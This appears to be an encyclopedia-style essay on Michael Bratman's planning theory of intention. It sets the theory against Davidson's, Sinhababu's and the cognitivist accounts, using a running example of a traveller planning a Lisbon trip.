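# The planning theory of agency: how intentions coordinate a person's or machine's actions over time

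## Why anyone would decide now about what to do later

The planning theory of agency is an account in the philosophy of action of what intentions are and what they do for the people who have them. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, has developed it since the early 1980s. According to the theory, people are planners who settle some questions about the future in advance, and their answers shape what they think about and do in the meantime. Philosophers debate the theory mostly as a claim about rationality. Computer scientists have borrowed from it to design programs that must act with limited time to calculate.

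The planning theory centres on future-directed intentions, such as intending in March to fly to Lisbon in May. To have one is to be settled now on doing something later. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why we don't "just cross our bridges when we come to them". Waiting has advantages. A person who decides in May knows everything she knew in March plus what she has learned since, including how she now feels about Lisbon, and she keeps every option open until she decides.

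Bratman has two answers. The first is that people are not "frictionless deliberators". Deliberation, or weighing options to decide between them, takes time and attention, which are often scarce at the moment of action. Deciding early lets people think when they have time and act on the result when they don't. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) contrast this with decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. An agent with unlimited resources could perhaps redo that calculation at every instant, but a real agent needs time for it, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that invalidate its assumptions. Kieran Setiya adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) that some occasions are bad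 for thinking however long they last. It is better to decide on Tuesday how to get home from Saturday's party than to decide at the end of the party.

Bratman's other answer is coordination. Much of what people do today pays off only if they, or somebody else, do something further next week.

Suppose Marta wants to spend a weekend in Lisbon with her sister. She needs a plane ticket, a room and a weekend off work, and each is useless to her without the others. Suppose also that she always does whatever she most wants to do at that moment. On Monday, just after talking to her sister on the phone, she wants the trip more than anything and buys a non-refundable ticket for the second weekend in May. On Wednesday she could book the room, but she would rather watch a film, and Thursday is much the same. On Friday a colleague comes to her desk and asks her to cover a shift on the Saturday of the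 trip. At that moment she wants to oblige him more than she wants to go to Lisbon, so she says yes. Each choice made sense given what she wanted at the time, but together they lost her the fare and the weekend.

Her sister is no better off, because nobody, including Marta, can tell her whether to keep those days free. If Marta had understood how she worked, she would have had good reason not to buy the ticket. Its value depended on what she would do on Friday, which she could only predict, as she might predict the weather.

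A defender of desire could fairly reply that Marta is short-sighted. On Wednesday she still wanted to see her sister, and if she had compared whole courses of action, with all their consequences, she would have seen that the film might make her miss Lisbon. That is true, and an agent who could make that comparison afresh at every turn might have much less use for intentions. Marta can't, which is Bratman's first answer again. But in some cases more calculation would not help. Suppose the second and third weekends in May are equally good. Weighing them will not pick one, yet the ticket and the room have to be for the same weekend. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, observes that people do settle on one of several equally attractive options, and treats the capacity to settle things in advance as a kind of universal means, useful whatever a person's goals are.

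Richard Holton (2009), in *Bratman on Intention*, a set of lecture notes for students at MIT, asks whether a judgement would be enough to cut deliberation short, without an intention. Marta might conclude on Monday that Lisbon is the best use of the weekend, remember that conclusion, and act on it later. Setiya allows that remembering such a judgement could keep a person's conduct coherent to some extent. But if neither of the two weekends is better, Marta has no judgement in favour of either to remember, and she still has to choose.

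### Desires, reasons and other terms

To believe something is to take it to be true, as Marta does when she believes that her flight leaves at seven. A desire, in the loose sense philosophers favour, is any state of being drawn towards something. The philosopher Donald Davidson preferred the term "pro attitude" because it covers moral convictions and lifelong tastes as well as sudden urges. A person can be drawn to something and still think it worthless. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, imagines a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes it would be worth doing.

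Intending goes further than wanting because it settles what to do. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing he doesn't have time for both, but he can't rationally intend to do both. A policy is a general intention about what to do whenever a certain kind of situation arises. For example, Marta might have a policy of never booking a flight that lands after midnight, so she doesn't have to reconsider the question for every trip.

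A problem with someone's intentions is synchronic if it exists at a single moment and diachronic if it appears only over time. If Marta intends to be in Lisbon on Saturday and also intends to be at work that day, her problem is synchronic. If she instead gives up the trip on Tuesday, takes it up again on Thursday and drops it on Friday, her intentions may never conflict at any one moment, and her problem is then diachronic.

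Akrasia is acting against what one currently judges best, as when a smoker concludes that she ought to quit but lights another cigarette. It differs from failing to stick to a plan, though the two are easy to confuse. When Marta agreed to the Saturday shift, she may have thought at that moment that helping her colleague was the best thing to do. If so, she was not akratic, even though agreeing ruined her weekend plans.

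Finally, a normative reason is a consideration that actually counts in favour of doing something. Marta has a normative reason to book the last cheap room now, because it will be gone by evening. The reason *for which* a person acts may not be a normative reason. As Davidson points out, a man's wish to humiliate an acquaintance can be his reason for snubbing him at a party, even if an onlooker would say that this was no reason to do it. The difference will matter because one of the longest-running disputes about plans is whether deciding to do something gives a person a normative reason to do it.

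### Three uses of "intention"

People use the word "intention" and its relatives in three ways, which Setiya illustrates with his work on an encyclopedia entry. He intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, which is an intention for the future. He is typing with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence, which is the intention with which he acts. And he is typing the words intentionally, which makes his typing an intentional action.

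Acting intentionally, acting with a further intention, and intending to do something later do not always occur together. Davidson describes a man who boards a plane marked "London" with the intention of getting on a plane to London, England, but the plane is bound for London, Ontario. He intentionally boards the plane marked "London", but he does not intentionally board a plane to Ontario, because an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone who drums her fingers for no particular reason does so intentionally without any further intention. A person can also intend to do something later without doing anything about it now.

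Even so, "intention" does not seem to have three unrelated meanings in the way that "bank" has two. Most philosophers since have therefore wanted to know what the uses have in common and which to explain first. Bratman warns that starting with action makes it tempting to suppose that an intention is only the right connection between an act, a desire and a belief. On this view, signalling for a cab by raising an arm would require a wish for a cab, a belief that raising an arm will get one, and a suitable causal link from these to the arm's movement. Bratman calls this a "glue theory". It has no obvious place for an intention about next Sunday, because there is not yet an act to connect to a desire and a belief.

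### From Anscombe to Bratman

The modern debate begins with the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes as the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action. Anscombe began with the three uses of the word "intention" and then turned to what people actually do. She proposed that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question does not apply if the person answers "I did not know I was doing that", but it still applies if the answer is "for no particular reason".

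In *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, Rachael Wiseman counts 46 of the 52 sections of Anscombe's *Intention* as concerned with intentional action and the intention with which people act. Anscombe returned to intentions about the future only at the very end, where she extended what she had said about the present. She held that "I am going to do it" expresses an intention rather than a mere forecast when the same question "Why?" applies to it. Wiseman also objects to reading the book as the rough draft of a theory, as people usually do. Anscombe wrote it during ethical disputes, including her public opposition to Oxford's award of an honorary degree to Harry Truman. On Wiseman's reading, she meant to describe accurately how people use the concept of intention, because moral philosophers no longer properly understood the question of what someone is doing.

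In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that a person acts for a reason when a pro attitude towards some kind of action, together with a belief that this action is of that kind, causes her to act. He called the pair her "primary reason". If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, he has some pro attitude towards pleasing her and believes that going to church will do it. The words "the intention with which James went to church" don't refer to anything further in his mind. Davidson called them syncategorematic, meaning that they have meaning only as part of a larger phrase, rather like "sake" in "for her sake". The theory's main attraction was that it explained intentional action without any mysterious acts of will.

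Luca Ferrero notes in *Intention*, however, that the 1963 account does not explain how an intention might guide conduct in the distant future or frame the deliberation that comes before it. Marta's desire and belief could still produce an act much later, at the end of a long causal chain, but they would not guide her conduct in the meantime. Her longing for Lisbon on Monday might somehow get her to the airport in May, but it would not get her to book a room on Wednesday.

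Davidson found the gap himself. His paper "Intending", presented in 1974 and published in 1978, considers someone who intends to build a squirrel house but has not deliberated about it, consciously decided to do it, or picked up a hammer. There is no action here for talk of intention to redescribe, so the intention must be a state of the person in its own right. This state, which Davidson called "pure intending", is probably also present in any action that takes much time. When a man starts writing the word "action", his attitude to writing the whole word while he forms the letter "a" is hard to distinguish from his attitude a moment before he started. Davidson had assumed that intending would be simple to explain once he had dealt with the other two uses of "intention". "I was wrong", he wrote. Intending had turned out to be the hardest of the three to explain, and the one on which the others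 depend. He went on to identify it with a kind of value judgement.

Davidson had conceded that there is a state of intending, and Bratman asked what it was for. He began with intentions about the future, departing from the order of inquiry he traced to Anscombe. In 1984 he observed that it sounds slightly off to say that someone already starting her car *intends* to start it, because talk of intending seems to be about the future. He concluded only that inquiry should not begin with intentions about the present, not that people have none. Bratman (1987) then developed his early papers into a book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which treats intentions as elements of partial plans that fix some matters and leave the details for later.

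### Where the positions part

Many philosophers now accept that people have intentions for the future and that these are useful, but they disagree about what such intentions are. Some still hope to reduce them to desires and beliefs. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, argue that to intend something is simply to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. Several philosophers who follow Anscombe hold that to intend an action is already to be in the process of doing it. Peter Carruthers, in *The Will*, agrees with Bratman at least that cognitive science uses a notion of intention that does not reduce to anything else.

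A separate dispute concerns the standards for judging plans. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, holds that plans should be consistent, include the necessary means, and have some stability over time, and he accepts that he must explain to sceptics why these are demands of rationality at all. One sceptic, Niko Kolodny, suspects that they reflect only a taste for "psychic tidiness".

Stability also raises problems. Bratman thinks a person can reasonably carry out a plan they would reasonably have dropped had they reconsidered it, so he needs a way to distinguish steadiness from stubbornness. Suppose that the day before the flight, nothing has changed except that Marta, tired after a long week, would now rather stay at home. Philosophers disagree about whether her decision in March counts at all against staying.

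## Bratman's planning theory: how partial plans coordinate action over time

Much of Bratman's theory explains how intending to do something differs from merely wanting to do it. If Marta had intended to go to Lisbon, and not just wanted to, her week would have changed long before the flight. She would have been looking for a room by Wednesday, and when her colleague asked about the shift, she could have said no without first weighing his gratitude against the pleasures of Lisbon.

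### Why the strongest desire is not an intention

Bratman (1987) named three central facts about intentions. They control conduct, they have inertia, and they serve as inputs to further reasoning about what to do. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu hopes to build intentions out of desires and beliefs, and lists these among the facts that critics say such accounts can't explain.

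An intention controls conduct in the sense that if Marta intends to board a flight, and still intends to when she sees that the time has come, she will normally board it or at least try. A very strong desire is different, though it can look the same because people often do what they most want. In March, Marta can want to go to Lisbon in May more than anything else and still truthfully tell her sister that she hasn't decided whether to go.

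Intentions have inertia, meaning they resist being reconsidered. Once Marta has settled on Lisbon, she will normally leave the question alone unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and Bratman counts this resistance as part of what an intention is. Desires have no such inertia. Marta can ask herself every evening which city she would most like to see, and if the answer is Lisbon on Monday and Porto on Tuesday, her tastes are fickle but she hasn't gone back on a decision.

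Even the strongest desire leaves a person free to do nothing about it. Someone can long to see Lisbon for thirty years, never look up a fare, and still be thinking clearly. But if she *intends* to go one weekend this May, she has to work out how to get there, and she can't also plan to work that weekend.

*Planning on a Prior Intention* (Alonso, 2020) describes two dimensions of Bratman's notion of commitment. One concerns the causal link between intention and action, and the other concerns how a person reasons before acting. Between March and May, when Marta has no flight to board, her commitment shows mostly in her reasoning.

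### A Sunday in Lisbon

In Bratman's example, he plans to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening and to meet an old friend the same day. The version here replaces him with Marta, who is flying home from Lisbon, and adds some times.

In March, Marta has three flights to choose from: Sunday at seven in the evening, Monday morning and Monday evening. She books the Sunday one. That settles which flight she will take but leaves nearly everything else about the day open, including how she will get to the airport. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives two reasons for leaving plans partial in this way. People have limited powers for working out details in advance, and they have limited knowledge, so it often makes sense to wait for more information. Marta trusts herself to work out how to get to the airport in good time.

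On the Thursday before the trip, she considers how to spend Sunday afternoon. She could see an old friend who lives in the city, visit a museum, go to the beach or stay in with her sister. She arranges to meet the friend from two until four in a café beside the hotel.

At breakfast on Sunday she still hasn't decided how to get to the airport, and she believes she must leave the hotel by five. Bratman calls this a problem of means. Means-end coherence requires a person to intend the means she believes she must intend to reach an intended end, and it applies to what she believes she needs to settle *now*, so the gap doesn't show that she planned badly in March. Leaving the question open did no harm for two months, but if it were still open by late afternoon, she would be intending to catch a plane she had no way of reaching.

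That problem narrows what she needs to think about. The castle and the tile museum are irrelevant because they won't get her to the airport. She could take the hotel's free shuttle at three, a city bus at half past four, or a cab at a quarter to five.

The shuttle leaves while she will be with her friend. Because she already intends to be in the café until four, she rules it out without asking whether it would be more comfortable than the bus. This is the filter of admissibility, by which existing plans rule out conflicting options before the agent weighs them. The filter excludes the shuttle even if it is the best of the three options on its merits.

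She then weighs the speed and convenience of the bus and the cab against their cost, and chooses the bus. Like her earlier intentions, this new one poses a problem of means, because she needs change for the fare, and it rules out a last walk by the river at twenty past four. At half past four she sees the bus and gets on.

### How much weighing the plan saves

Because Marta already had a plan, she weighed only two options. If she had come down to breakfast with nothing decided, she would have faced 36 combinations of three flights, four ways of spending the afternoon and three ways to the airport. She would also have had to notice that some of these were impossible, since she can't take the three o'clock shuttle to a Sunday flight and also stay in the café until four.

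The comparison makes the plan look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the three flights she weighed in March and the four afternoons she weighed on Thursday. Including those, she weighed nine options, but in small batches and mostly when she had time to think. The savings grow with the number of questions. Ten questions with three possible answers each give 30 options to weigh if she settles them one at a time, but 59,049 combinations if she leaves them all open, because the options then multiply instead of adding.

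A person without plans would find some other shortcut rather than work through 59,049 combinations. But some of the 36 courses of action would no longer be open to her. By Sunday morning the friend would have made other arrangements, and the seven o'clock flight might be full. Marta had those options only because she had committed herself earlier.

Planning in stages can miss the best combination of choices. Perhaps the Monday evening flight, an afternoon at the beach and the free shuttle would have suited her best, but once she had booked for Sunday, she was unlikely to find out. Whether planning in stages reduces deliberation also depends on conflicts being easier to spot than the merits of options are to compare. For this reason, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, insist that a filter in a computer program must take less calculation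 than the deliberation it replaces.

### Plans within plans

Bratman, Israel and Pollack describe two ways a plan can be partial. A plan is temporally partial if it covers some periods of time and not others. For example, a lecturer may plan to teach until noon, buy a book on the way back, attend a meeting and later fetch her child from school, without having decided what to do between the meeting and the school run. A plan is structurally partial if it includes an end but not all the means to it. The lecturer may have decided to buy the book, but not which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use.

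Structural partiality gives plans a hierarchy, with means under the ends they serve. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* gives the example of someone who has to feed a family of four for a weekend. She intends to cook pasta on Saturday, so she needs the ingredients, and to get them she needs to go to the shop. She intends to buy cheese but no particular amount, and it doesn't matter whether she puts the oil or the pasta in the trolley first.

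This arrangement lets a person change the lower parts of a plan while keeping the upper ones. If Marta hears at four o'clock that the buses have stopped running, she gives up the bus but still intends to catch the plane. Her plan again lacks a necessary means, so she takes the cab. If the airline cancels the flight, she loses her reason for taking the bus or the cab. A person who had only memorised a list of things to do on Sunday could not tell which items to replace and which to cross out.

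The more of a plan a person has filled in, the more it rules out. Bratman and colleagues point out that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book and pay for it in cash. It need not conflict with a plan simply to buy the book, because the person could pay by card. Settling details early therefore has a drawback besides the risk that circumstances will change, because later plans have to fit around each added detail.

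### Policies

Policies filter options as plans for a single occasion do. Marta has a policy of never booking a flight that lands after midnight. If she saw a fourth flight home in March, leaving at ten on Sunday night and landing at half past twelve, she would have ruled it out under this policy before comparing the other three.

Policies can also require people to find means of carrying them out. If Marta has a policy of telephoning her mother every Sunday, she has to find fifteen minutes for the call this Sunday. The call goes into her plan for the day alongside the café and the bus, although she never decided to make this particular call.

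A policy, unlike an intention about a single occasion, remains after it has been acted on. Marta's intention to take the half past four bus ends once she has taken it, but her policy about late flights still applies to later trips. The policy can also survive an exception. If her mother falls ill and the only seat home is on the late flight, she can take it without giving up the policy.

### Counting on oneself

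When Marta arranged to meet her friend, she assumed she would be in Lisbon. Alonso calls this prior-success planning, in which someone forms an intention that she assumes can succeed only if she first carries out an earlier one. His example is a man who intends to spend the weekend in Chicago and, on that basis, plans to go to a basketball game there on Saturday and have lunch with a friend on Sunday. Planning the means to an end is different, since Marta buys a plane ticket in order to get to Lisbon and doesn't have to be there first for the purchase to work.

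The Marta who lived by desire could also predict her own actions, but she had poor grounds for doing so. Bratman uses the three marks to explain why a planner does better. Because an intention controls conduct, has inertia and guides reasoning about means, it supports the expectation that the person will act on it. In Bratman's example of writing a book, the early stages call for sacrifices that will be worthwhile only if the author finishes, and it helps her to know that she doesn't treat every new consideration as an excuse to reopen the decision. Other people rely on the same steadiness, and will go further out of their way to meet a friend for lunch if they know that she doesn't readily change her mind.

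However, Bratman thinks a person can intend to do something difficult, such as a rescue, without believing either that she will succeed or that she will fail. The philosopher David Velleman objects that this makes it hard to see how intentions could coordinate anything. If a man has no view on whether he will be in Chicago on Saturday, neither he nor anyone else seems to have a reason to plan on his being there. Bratman answers that the man can plan conditionally, intending to go to the game if he gets to Chicago and to cook dinner at home if he doesn't.

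Alonso thinks a person can do more than that, because she can rely on something without believing it. A climber may rely on a rope without being sure it will hold her. Her reliance can be justified if she has good reason to think that relying on the rope will help her reach her goal and lacks sufficient evidence that it will break. Similarly, if Marta hears that airline staff are considering a strike, she may stop believing she will get to Lisbon and still arrange to meet her friend there.

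Alonso allows that someone in this position might also buy a refundable ticket and form a back-up plan. These precautions are sensible, which suggests that the odds still matter. As a strike becomes more likely, Marta should stake less on her arrival, whether or not she keeps relying on it. But Alonso's case shows that she doesn't have to wait until she is confident of one plan before building another on it. If she waited, she could make few plans two months ahead.

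### Why an intention is not just one more reason

Bratman rejects the simpler view that deciding to do something gives Marta an extra reason to do it, which she adds to the others. In Setiya's summary, Bratman argues that this view is both too weak and too strong.

Treating an intention as just one reason among many is too weak, because other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose Marta intends to catch the seven o'clock flight and believes she has to arrange transport to the airport by now. However fine the weather, she can't reasonably keep that intention and make no arrangement; she has to either find a way to the airport or give up the flight. But if her intention were just one reason for arranging transport, the pleasure of another hour in the sun might outweigh it, and she could reasonably go on intending to fly without arranging a way to get there.

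The proposal is also too strong. Suppose that in March staying at home was slightly better for Marta than going to Lisbon, with scores of 10 and 9, but she carelessly decided on Lisbon anyway. If deciding on an option adds 2 to its score, Lisbon now scores 11, and her careless decision has made it the better choice. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. If it were possible, a person could justify almost any slightly inferior choice by making it.

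On Bratman's view, a person's intentions determine which questions she has to answer and which answers are open to her. Her ordinary desires and beliefs then determine how she weighs those answers. Marta compared the bus with the cab because she intended to fly home and needed a way to the airport, but that intention didn't favor either option. Bratman calls such considerations "framework reasons". They shape what it is rational for her to decide, but their force ultimately comes from how the whole practice of planning helps satisfy her rational desires.

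The filter doesn't allow bootstrapping, because Bratman doesn't say that every option that passes it is reasonable. He claims that *if* it was reasonable to form an intention, and has been reasonable since then not to reconsider it, it is reasonable to carry it out. Marta's careless decision fails the first condition. She no longer considers staying at home, which would be better, but that doesn't make her trip reasonable. Even if the bus is still the best way to the airport, she shouldn't have decided to go.

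Setiya adds that the argument allows for intentions to provide some reasons, as long as the action would have been rational without them. If the second and third weekends in May are equally good, deciding on the second might give Marta a reason to prefer it from then on, since choosing it would have been rational anyway.

### What the theory demands, and the original case for it

Bratman distinguishes a weak and a strong form of consistency among intentions. Intentions are weakly consistent if they could all fit into one plan that doesn't contradict itself, and strongly consistent if that plan also fits what the person believes. Suppose Marta intends to stay in a café until four and catch a bus at half past. These intentions are weakly consistent. But if she learns that the café is an hour's walk from the bus stop and believes she has no quicker way to get there, they are not strongly consistent.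 Bratman's theory requires strong consistency because a plan has to be workable given what the planner believes.

In his *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman also lists "agglomerativity" among the norms. Roughly, it is irrational to hold two intentions separately if one could not rationally combine them into a single intention to do both. Marta's plans for Lisbon and the Saturday shift therefore clash even if she never thinks about them together.

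Besides consistency, the theory requires means-end coherence and stability. The demand for stability weighs against reopening settled questions, especially when nothing new has come up. Plans can still change, and Cariani distinguishes reconsidering a plan, which reopens the question, from revising it, which may or may not follow. According to a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman thinks that anyone who dismisses these demands shows incompetence.

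Bratman's original case for the demands was pragmatic. In 1984 he defended only consistency, arguing that intentions that can't all be carried out coordinate badly. By 1987 he defended the other demands the same way, by their "long-run contribution to getting what we (rationally) want". If Marta never filled in her plans, she would have a plane ticket but miss her flight. If she reconsidered her choice of flight in May, she would also have to reconsider the room, the café and her weekend off, which she had arranged around it. If she did this often, her sister would stop keeping weekends free for her.

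The qualification "rationally" matters because planning efficiently for a foolish desire is of little benefit. Bratman assumed for the sake of argument that practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying rational desires. He thought that most of what he said would also hold on other views, including one that ties rationality to an objectively good life. On either view, Marta would need to have tickets and rooms, and her friends would need to turn up.

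The argument is strongest as a case for general habits. Over many years, someone who kept her plans consistent, filled them in on time and mostly left them alone would very probably get more of what she wanted than someone who didn't. The argument's implications are less clear for a single occasion when an incoherent plan would do no harm, and critics have concentrated on such occasions. Bratman still makes this pragmatic argument but no longer relies on it alone. In his later work he argues that the same norms also track the conditions under which a planner governs her own life, both at a moment and over time.

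## Rival accounts: intention as desire, as belief, or as action under way

Someone could accept Bratman's story of how Marta caught her plane and still deny that she needed a special state of intending to do it. Perhaps a judgement about what was worth doing, or a strong desire together with the right beliefs, kept her on course between March and May. Perhaps her belief that she would go did so. Or perhaps she was already going to Lisbon in March, just as someone who has only turned on the oven is already baking a cake.

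The time between a decision and the first step towards carrying it out is a good test of these proposals. Suppose Marta thinks the second and third weekends in May are equally good. On Monday she chooses the second weekend, but she can't buy anything until payday on Thursday. If her decision has changed anything by Tuesday, each account has to explain what changed.

### Judging that the trip is desirable

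Once Davidson had accepted that people can intend things they have not begun to do, he tried to explain how without adding anything mysterious to the mind. He started from desires, which he took to correspond to prima facie judgements that an action is desirable *in so far as* it has some feature. A person who wants something sweet judges that eating a thing is desirable in so far as it is sweet. If she judged instead that eating *any* sweet thing is desirable, and also that eating poison is undesirable, she would contradict herself over a poisoned sweet.

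To act, a person must also judge that the feature is enough to act on, which Davidson called an all-out judgement. In 1978 he proposed that an intention for the future simply is an all-out judgement, made in the light of what the person believes about the future. Marta thinks the trip is desirable in so far as she will see her sister, and undesirable in so far as it will use up her savings. On his account, she intends to go when she judges that going is desirable, without any "in so far as".

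Davidson's proposal puts intentions in the same family as desires but separates them from mere wishes. In his example, he wants to go to London next week but doesn't intend to, because the trip would interfere with things he wants more. The proposal also explains why Marta can say she intends to go without adding "unless I fall ill, the airline fails, or something else stops me." Her intention depends on her assumption that none of these things will happen, but the assumption isn't part of what she intends.

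Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems desirable, and thought it need not be anything like a commitment. Marta can still reason later from her judgement that she ought to go to the conclusion that she ought to buy a ticket, since going requires one. Setiya therefore doubts that Davidson neglected coordination as completely as Bratman claimed.

Choices between equally attractive options are the main difficulty for the view that an intention is an all-out judgement in favour of an action. Ulatowski (2021), in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan’s Ass*, describes Bratman's example of a person who finds bookshops A and B equally attractive but can stop at only one. If an all-out judgement for A means that A is better than the alternatives, he can't intend to go to either shop, although people make such choices all the time. If it means only that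 A is at least as good as the alternatives, the same is true of B, so he would intend to visit both while knowing that he can't.

Eugene Chislenko accepts that nobody can intend either of two equal options. According to Setiya, Chislenko thinks a person can drift, without intending anything, until one option stands out. That might save Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal bales of hay in the old story, because it may end up slightly closer to one bale. But some options are too different to count as equal even though neither is better. If Marta can't rank a weekend in Lisbon against a weekend walking in the Alps, she still won't be able to rank them if one fare drops by ten euros.

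Ulatowski defends Davidson by pointing out that an all-out judgement can take into account everything relevant, including the person's plans. But Marta can't use a plan to judge between the weekends until she has made that plan. Ulatowski also doubts that plans solve the problem, since settling on one of two equal options doesn't show that it was the right one. That is true, but Bratman claimed only that a person can settle on an option without thinking it better.

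Davidson's view also has trouble with akrasia, since the akratic smoker's intention seems to go against her judgement. Davidson replied that she judges quitting better only relative to the considerations she has in view, and judges all-out that smoking is better. Few philosophers have found this convincing, because it seems possible to think without qualification that the balance of reasons favours quitting and still not intend to quit.

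### Arranging desires and beliefs

Sinhababu does without the all-out judgement and returns to what Bratman calls the desire-belief model. On his account, Marta intends to see her sister if three things are true. She desires to see her. She believes that a certain situation will arise, such as her flight's boarding, in which doing something, such as walking to the gate, would make seeing her sister more likely. And if she came to believe that the flight was boarding, this desire and belief would set her walking without further practical reasoning.

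A desire pulls a person towards an action with a force equal to the desire's strength multiplied by how much the action would raise the chance of satisfying it. Suppose a traveller's desire to see her sister has a strength of 10, and boarding would raise the chance by 0.9. She is pulled towards the gate with a force of 9. She also has a desire of strength 6 for a quiet weekend, which going home would be certain to satisfy, so she is pulled towards home with a force of only 6, and she boards. Because the action only has to make the result more likely, a basketball player can intend to score from beyond the halfway line while expecting to miss.

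Sinhababu argues mainly that this simple account explains the features of intention that Bratman thought it couldn't. Desires combined with beliefs about means move people to act, so intentions control conduct. Desires also direct attention to whatever might satisfy them, which is why Marta finds herself thinking about rooms and buses. Her beliefs about what she will do keep her from making conflicting plans. Similarly, if Mike believes at eight in the morning that by noon he will intend to go to the library, and will go, he won't plan to be elsewhere at noon, even if at eight he has no desire to go.

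Inertia is harder to explain, because desires come and go. Michael Ridge (1998), whose proposal Sinhababu discusses, suggested that someone who intends to do something also wants not to deliberate about it any more unless relevant information turns up. Sinhababu objects that a person with this desire would keep watching her own mind for signs of deliberation, whereas people who have decided usually just stop thinking about the question. He thinks this needs no special explanation, since people also don't reconsider their beliefs until something prompts them to.

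Sinhababu thinks it is more important to explain why people sometimes reconsider when they have learned nothing new. In his example, Susie has decided to leave Robert and knows exactly how he will plead with her. When he does, she changes her mind. Sinhababu's explanation is that vivid images strengthen desires, so an intention is only as stable as the desires behind it.

That fits Susie's case, but Marta's is harder to explain. Sinhababu describes a woman called Tanya who switches between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar, as her desires fluctuate. Marta's desires for the two weekends are just as close. Once she has bought a ticket, going on the third weekend would cost her a second fare, so her desires will favour the second. Until Thursday, though, she should be as changeable as Tanya. Her belief that she will go on the second weekend might steady her, but on Sinhababu's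 account people infer such beliefs from what they intend, and the desires that should make up her intention are tied. A defender could add a desire to leave the matter settled, but that is close to Ridge's proposal. Experiments can help show how far people stick to a goal beyond what its current appeal would explain, but reinforcement learning, which models choice as learning from reward, offers a rival explanation of the results.

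### Believing that one will act

Sinhababu holds that the belief that one will act usually accompanies an intention, while cognitivists about intention hold that it is part of the intention. Ordinary speech gives the cognitivists some support. The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to go, but I might not", and people who have made up their minds usually say "I'm going to Lisbon", which sounds like a statement of fact. Cognitivism might also explain what the three uses of "intention" have in common. Anscombe held that a person who is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it without having to observe herself. If so, all three uses may involve a belief about what one is doing or is going to do.

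Not every such belief is an intention, since Marta may believe that she will trip on the aeroplane steps without intending to. Gilbert Harman at first proposed that an intention is a belief that concludes practical reasoning. He later proposed that it is a belief that can guide and motivate action through practical thought, and Setiya has developed a similar view. In his early account, David Velleman instead proposed that people have a general desire for self-knowledge. If Marta expects to go to Lisbon, this desire moves her to go, because going will prove her right. Bratman objected that the desire should then also move her to trip on the steps if she expects to.

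In *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Ratoff (2023) goes further and treats all practical reasoning as prediction. On this view, a person deciding what to do is working out what she will do, partly from evidence about the ends she has pursued before. Ratoff argues that a mind with one kind of reasoning is simpler than a mind with two. Choices between equal options look difficult for this version, since evidence that favours neither weekend doesn't support predicting either.

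The best argument for cognitivism is that it explains why plans have to fit together. Marta's intentions for Saturday clash. If intending involves believing, she believes that she will be in Lisbon and that she will be at work, and she knows that she can't be in both places. These beliefs can't all be true, so she is contradicting herself. Some cognitivists try to derive means-end coherence in a similar way, though Bratman disputes the derivation. Cognitivism also helps explain how intentions coordinate conduct. From Monday onwards, Marta believes that she will be away on the second weekend, so she can plan around it as she would around a public holiday.

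However, people seem to intend things they doubt they will do. Davidson imagines someone pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies, with no idea whether all ten are legible. Setiya discusses a forgetful man who intends to post some bills on his way to work but doesn't believe he will. Harman and Velleman reply that in such cases people intend only to try. But the forgetful man may not believe he will even try.

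Setiya suggests that forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act than she would otherwise be. Sinhababu answers with a counterexample. A wizard has falsely convinced Bridget, who fidgets, that if she ever intends to bounce in her chair, she will freeze while seeming to herself to bounce. When a demon appears that eats anyone who isn't bouncing, she bounces intentionally, but her intention makes her less confident that she is bouncing.

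Weakening the link with belief also weakens the argument about consistency. If Marta is 60 per cent confident that she will be in Lisbon on Saturday and 60 per cent confident that she will be at work, she has made a mistake, because the chances of two things that can't both happen can't add up to more than 100 per cent. If she is 40 per cent confident of each, she hasn't made that mistake, but intending both still looks like bad planning. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, gives the example of someone who is trying to fix his car but doubts that he can. Pouring acid into the engine at the same time would be irrational, but it wouldn't conflict with a belief that he will succeed, because he has no such belief.

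The planning theory also has an awkward case. Suppose Marta enters two competitions whose organisers won't give both prizes to the same person. She can sensibly aim at both prizes, but she can't consistently intend to win both. Bratman answers such cases by saying that she intends to try for each prize but only "endeavours" to win it. Hugh McCann objected that this adds mental states that look very much like intentions. Bratman's answer also resembles what Harman and Velleman say about the forgetful man.

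Davidson thought the strongest argument against identifying intentions with beliefs was that we have different reasons for each. A sailor sees a squall coming and intends to reef the mainsail, because reefing it will stop the boat from capsizing. That is a reason to reef the sail, but it is not in itself evidence that he will. Grice called forming a belief for such reasons "licensed wishful thinking". Harman and Velleman reply that forming the belief supplies the evidence for it. If the sailor knows that his intentions are usually effective, once he has formed this one he has good reason to expect to act on it. Critics answer that by the same reasoning a man could believe he can leap a chasm, if believing it would make it true. Setiya suggests that people may form such beliefs without prior evidence when they know how to do what they intend, as the sailor does.

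### Being already under way

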